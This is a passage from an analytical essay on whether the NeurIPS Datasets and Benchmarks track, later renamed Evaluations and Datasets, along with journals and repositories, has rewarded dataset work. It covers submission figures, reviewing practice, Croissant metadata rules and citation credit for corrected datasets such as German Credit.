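The experiments on preference data support part of this. Random errors did little damage there, so cleaning that catches only occasional slips may achieve little. Systematic errors are hard to see once they are in the data, so better collection is the surest protection against them. Checking is the most difficult of the requests, because where a preference has no right answer, somebody has to decide whose judgement counts before anyone can call a label wrong.

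## What happened when conferences began rewarding datasets

If data work is scarce because it goes unrewarded, rewarding it should produce more. NeurIPS created such a reward in 2021 with its Datasets and Benchmarks track, which had its own reviewers and rules.

The track's founders, Vanschoren and Yeung (2021), wrote in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* that the conference gave people too little incentive to work on data. It had recently accepted fewer than five papers a year that focused on new datasets, and about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. They blamed this partly on review rules designed for algorithms. NeurIPS normally hides authors' names from reviewers, which is often impossible with a dataset. Reviewers also need to check things about a dataset that they wouldn't for an algorithm, such as how its builders collected the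 data and whether it will stay available. The new track let reviewers see authors' names and required authors to supply this information.

Fewer than five acceptances a year is very low, but we can't conclude that reviewers were hostile without also knowing how many dataset papers researchers submitted. Those who expected a rejection may not have submitted theirs.

### Growth compared with the main track

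*Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021) reports that the track received 484 papers in its first year and accepted 174. It estimates that 55% of the accepted papers introduced datasets, 20% benchmarks and 25% both. Roughly 140 therefore contained a new dataset, up from fewer than five.

The later figures for the track come from NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), which has no figures for 2022. The main-track figures come from Paper Copilot's *nips statistics* and, for 2025, from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

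| Year | Submissions to the datasets track | Submissions to the main track | Datasets-track submissions per 100 in the main track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 9,122 | 5.3 |
| 2022 | no figure | 10,411 | – |
| 2023 | 987 | 12,345 | 8.0 |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 15,671 | 11.6 |
| 2025 | 1,995 | 21,575 | 9.2 |

From 2021 to 2023, the track grew by 104% and the main track by 35%. In 2024 alone, the track grew by 84% and the main track by 27%. The pattern reversed in 2025, when the track grew by only 10% and the main track by 38%.

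Most of the 484 papers in the first year probably described work that was already under way, because good datasets take a long time to make. Checking ImageNet's pictures took about two years, even with thousands of paid workers. The founders announced the track in 2021 and set deadlines of 4 June and 23 August, so authors had less than eight months' notice. The first-year jump is decent evidence for the reward claim, since it suggests people were already doing publishable data work for which NeurIPS had offered almost no place, but it is little help in judging whether the reward made anybody do more.

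Any new work the track prompted should appear in the growth after 2021, but that growth has several other possible causes. Some authors would otherwise have sent the same paper to another conference, or to the main track, where submissions fell by 345 between 2020 and 2021. Chatbots also became popular during these years, and researchers needed new tests for them regardless of what NeurIPS did. A stronger study would count dataset papers at all the main conferences before and after dataset tracks were introduced, and compare conferences that opened one with those that didn't.

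The slowdown in 2025 is also hard to explain. The chairs see it as a sign that the track has matured. The track may also have stopped attracting authors who chose it because it was easier to get into. In 2021 it accepted 36% of submissions, compared with 26% for the main track, but by 2024 the rates were almost identical, at 25.3% and 25.8%. The higher early rate might only mean that the early papers were better, not that the track was easier to get into. New hosting requirements took effect in 2025 too, and a single year's figures can't separate these effects.

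### More reward for testing than for training

Most of the reward has gone to evaluation data. NeurIPS reported that 84% of the papers accepted to the track in 2025 introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation. If the track again accepted about a quarter of submissions, the other 16% would be around 80 papers, and some of those must have been audits, tools or studies of existing data.

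Comparing this with the first year, when only 25% of papers combined a dataset with a benchmark, doesn't show that training data was displaced, because the categories "dataset" and "benchmark" don't correspond to training and test data. Many of the 2021 papers filed under "datasets" may have presented test sets, and a benchmark published in 2025 may come with a large training set that people use for years. Nobody has published a count that separates training from testing uses.

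The track emphasized testing from the start, so it would naturally attract benchmarks. The founders opened their announcement with "There are no good models without good data", but the problem they described was that researchers couldn't find good datasets on which to evaluate their algorithms. They complained about toy problems and about a handful of popular test sets that helped people get papers accepted.

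Some of the best public work on training data appeared in the track, including DataComp, DataComp-LM and FineWeb. All three evaluated data by training models on it, and the first two were contests, so they fit well in a venue about benchmarks. It is less clear whether the track helped someone who spends a year correcting an old training set very much.

### How reviewers judged datasets

In 2021 the track had 548 reviewers and 33 area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers. In 2025 it had 2,680 reviewers and 281 area chairs. They had to judge a kind of work for which the field has few shared standards.

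The 2025 chairs noticed that scores in the track seemed higher than in the main track and bunched together. One reason they give is that a dataset is less often "technically incorrect" than a method. The audits suggest that errors in datasets are also harder for reviewers to spot, because a dataset with thousands of wrong labels can look sound in the paper that describes it, while a proof can be checked on the page.

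The chairs' other reason is that merit is subjective. A dataset that fills a gap in a small research area may be as valuable as one for a famous problem, and a numerical score isn't enough to decide which deserves a place. They therefore had senior area chairs rank the papers in their group and write a justification for any paper they ranked below the track's average score of 4.25.

After the 2025 decisions, 851 authors and 155 reviewers answered a NeurIPS survey. Of the authors, 58% agreed that the new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough, 15% saw little effect, and 25% said that review quality needed to improve. Some of this last group complained that reviewers cared more about methodological novelty than real-world impact, a preference the track was meant to avoid. NeurIPS doesn't report how many made this complaint, or whether they were mostly authors whose papers had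 been rejected.

Of the reviewers who answered the survey, 11%, or about 17 people, had judged only the papers and had not looked at the datasets. If each paper had three reviewers who behaved independently, about 30% of papers would have had at least one reviewer who never opened the data, but hardly any would have had three. The true share of reviewers who skipped the data may be higher, because fewer than 6% of the track's reviewers responded, and careless reviewers were probably less likely to do so.

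Closer ties with the main track may have contributed to the complaint about novelty. The two tracks now recruit reviewers and area chairs together. The blog post *NeurIPS 2025 Area Chair Experience* describes its writer's surprise at being assigned to datasets, having last worked on them many years before. Reviewers who usually assess methods papers may look for a new method in a dataset paper. The chairs wanted the alignment so that dataset papers would carry the same weight as any others, but there is a trade-off between being taken seriously and being judged by suitable standards.

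### Croissant and the effect of making rules compulsory

Some of the new requirements concern Croissant, a standard machine-readable format for describing datasets. A Croissant file records details such as the dataset's name, licence, web address and structure, so a program can load the data without anyone first working out how the folders are organised. The dataset-hosting sites Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Dataverse generate the basic file automatically. Software then checks the file and gives reviewers a short report.

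NeurIPS encouraged authors to supply a Croissant file in 2024, which many found burdensome, and required one in 2025. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025) explain in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that reviewers had lacked a reliable way to check whether datasets followed good practice. The 2025 rules also required authors to put their data in a repository or on another host that would keep it available.

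Most files complied, but in initial submissions 11.9% lacked licence information and 4.9% lacked a description. By contrast, *The Data Provenance Initiative* had found no stated licence for about 70% of the text datasets it traced on popular sharing sites. The two groups of datasets are very different, but a gap that large suggests that a compulsory field works.

The format's Responsible AI extension covers how people collected the data, its likely biases and any sensitive content. It was optional in 2025, and few authors filled it in. The chairs made it compulsory for 2026, as Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*.

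A complete file can still be useless. A program can confirm that the "biases" field contains text, but not that the text is true or that anybody thought about it. Gebru and colleagues advised against automating datasheets for a similar reason. Under the 2026 instructions, reviewers are to use their own judgement and report placeholder text, so the check still depends on busy reviewers.

### Why the track became "Evaluations and Datasets"

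In 2026 the organisers renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets. In their announcement (NeurIPS, 2026), they explained that scientific disagreements often come from differences in how people test systems, and that as models become more alike, the choice of test increasingly determines the conclusion. They wanted evaluation to be a subject of research in its own right, including studies of why existing benchmarks fail. Vanschoren, who had co-founded the track to encourage data work, was one of the five chairs who signed the announcement.

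Datasets remain in scope, but authors now have to explain what claims a dataset supports, on what assumptions, and with what limitations. The reviewing guidelines from NeurIPS (2026) state that "Datasets-as-endpoints don't meet the bar on their own." For training data, the FAQ from NeurIPS (2026) requires a paper to demonstrate that the dataset improves results on a stated task and measure, such as accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy or alignment. A dataset with only the "potential" to improve a model is out of scope.

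Good reasons support this test. The FineWeb team found that sensible-looking ways of cleaning web text could fail to improve a model, so a builder's confidence is weak evidence that a training set is good. A demonstration also gives reviewers something to assess besides size. The revised track is open to neglected work such as audits, documentation methods and negative results. Under the guidelines, originality doesn't require a new method, and reviewers should reward authors for being open about limitations. If reviewers follow that advice, builders will have less reason to hide a dataset's flaws.

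The main objection to requiring a demonstration is its cost. A team that has spent its grant recording speakers of a little-studied language may have no money left to train models, and the companies and universities with the most computing power will meet the requirement most easily. The value of some datasets also becomes clear only later. The FAQ gives the 2009 ImageNet paper as an example of what belongs in the track, because it demonstrated the dataset's value on three tasks. Those demonstrations used the methods of the day, and the result that made ImageNet famous came three years later. The example suggests that a modest experiment is enough, which would answer much of the objection if reviewers interpret the rule the same way.

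Another risk is crowding. The organisers expect evaluation papers that used to go to the main track to move to this one, where they will compete with datasets for reviewers' attention. Curators of training data might then become a minority in a venue founded partly for them.

Rules about access also exclude some data. Authors must make their datasets public by the time the final paper is due. They may restrict access to sensitive material such as medical records, but only through an established procedure that is quick, open to a large section of the public and likely to last for many years. Even a carefully made hospital dataset wouldn't qualify if the hospital required a separate agreement with each research group. The rules make sense for a conference that wants people to be able to check results, but they deny credit to some of the most laborious data work.

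It is too early to tell which effect is larger. NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published the renamed track's submission or acceptance figures before the conference opened in December 2026. The main track accepted 7,896 papers, according to Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*. That is 49% more than the year before, so the renamed track would need to have grown by about half to keep pace. Authors now have to state their main type of contribution, and publishing the totals for each type would at least show how many papers are about datasets and how many are about evaluation.

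### Journals, repositories and citations

Journals, like conference tracks, can give researchers credit for work on data. The *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research* publishes peer-reviewed papers on data, and Nature's *Scientific Data* publishes descriptions of datasets from many sciences. Vanschoren and Yeung thought that dataset journals tended to focus on the data and give less coverage to its use in machine learning, a gap that a specialist journal can fill.

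Language researchers had such venues much earlier. The Language Resources and Evaluation Conference has published papers on corpora since 1998. That may be one reason language researchers build more of their own datasets, though text is also easier to obtain than images. A dedicated venue doesn't guarantee citations, as the dataset track in software engineering has shown.

*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), which draws partly on its writers' experience as repository curators, recommends citing datasets directly. Researchers may now mention a dataset by a nickname, or cite only the paper that introduced it. A repository can give the dataset a DOI, the kind of permanent identifier journals give to articles, and supply a ready-made citation. It can also list the people who maintain the data and count how often others use it. OpenML,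 for example, records downloads and the number of experiments run on each dataset.

This would help people get credit for repairing datasets, a problem that conference tracks barely address. The German Credit dataset, which dates from 1994, describes a bank's customers and whether each was a good or bad risk. Its documentation in the UCI repository mixes up or misdescribes the categories of eight variables. For example, the housing code listed as "own" means "rent". Ulrike Groemping traced the papers that described the data's origins, worked out the correct codes and donated a corrected version in 2019, but the faulty version has been very widely used.

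Benchmark users had little reason to notice that the category names were swapped, because the swap doesn't change a classifier's accuracy, only what a person would conclude from it about renters and homeowners. With a separate identifier for each version, a paper that used the corrected data could credit the person who corrected it, and readers could tell which version was used for a result. The Iris dataset, a table of flower measurements used by many students, has circulated in several versions with different numbers, so published scores on it aren't always comparable.

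Usage counts are easy to misread. A script that downloads a dataset every night adds 365 downloads a year, and a dataset for a rare disease may have few users but be indispensable to them. Funders who want to know whether anyone uses the datasets they paid for would still learn more with these counts than without them.

### Whether the credit reaches careers

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of this helps people get hired or promoted, but there is reason to expect some effect. The track's papers appeared in separate proceedings in 2021 and now appear in the main NeurIPS proceedings, so an employer who counts NeurIPS papers will count a dataset paper too.

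Prizes may also help. NeurIPS (2026) gave three of its nine paper awards that year to the Evaluations and Datasets track, a large share for the track's size. Each track chose its own winners, so the split reflects how the organisers set up the awards, not a comparison of papers across tracks. One of the main track's best papers offers a way to make good use of people's checking time, by choosing which wildlife recordings and photographs an ecologist should review when there are too many to check by hand. That problem reached the main track as a statistical method, which is how data work had earned respect before.

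Employers could also treat the datasets track as second-rate, and practitioners interviewed in 2020 said it was papers about models that helped people find jobs. Researchers could test this by comparing the later jobs of doctoral students who published their first NeurIPS papers in the same year but in different tracks. Students who choose data work may differ in other ways that affect their careers, so it would be more convincing to run an experiment in which hiring committees rate invented CVs that are identical except for the main paper's track.
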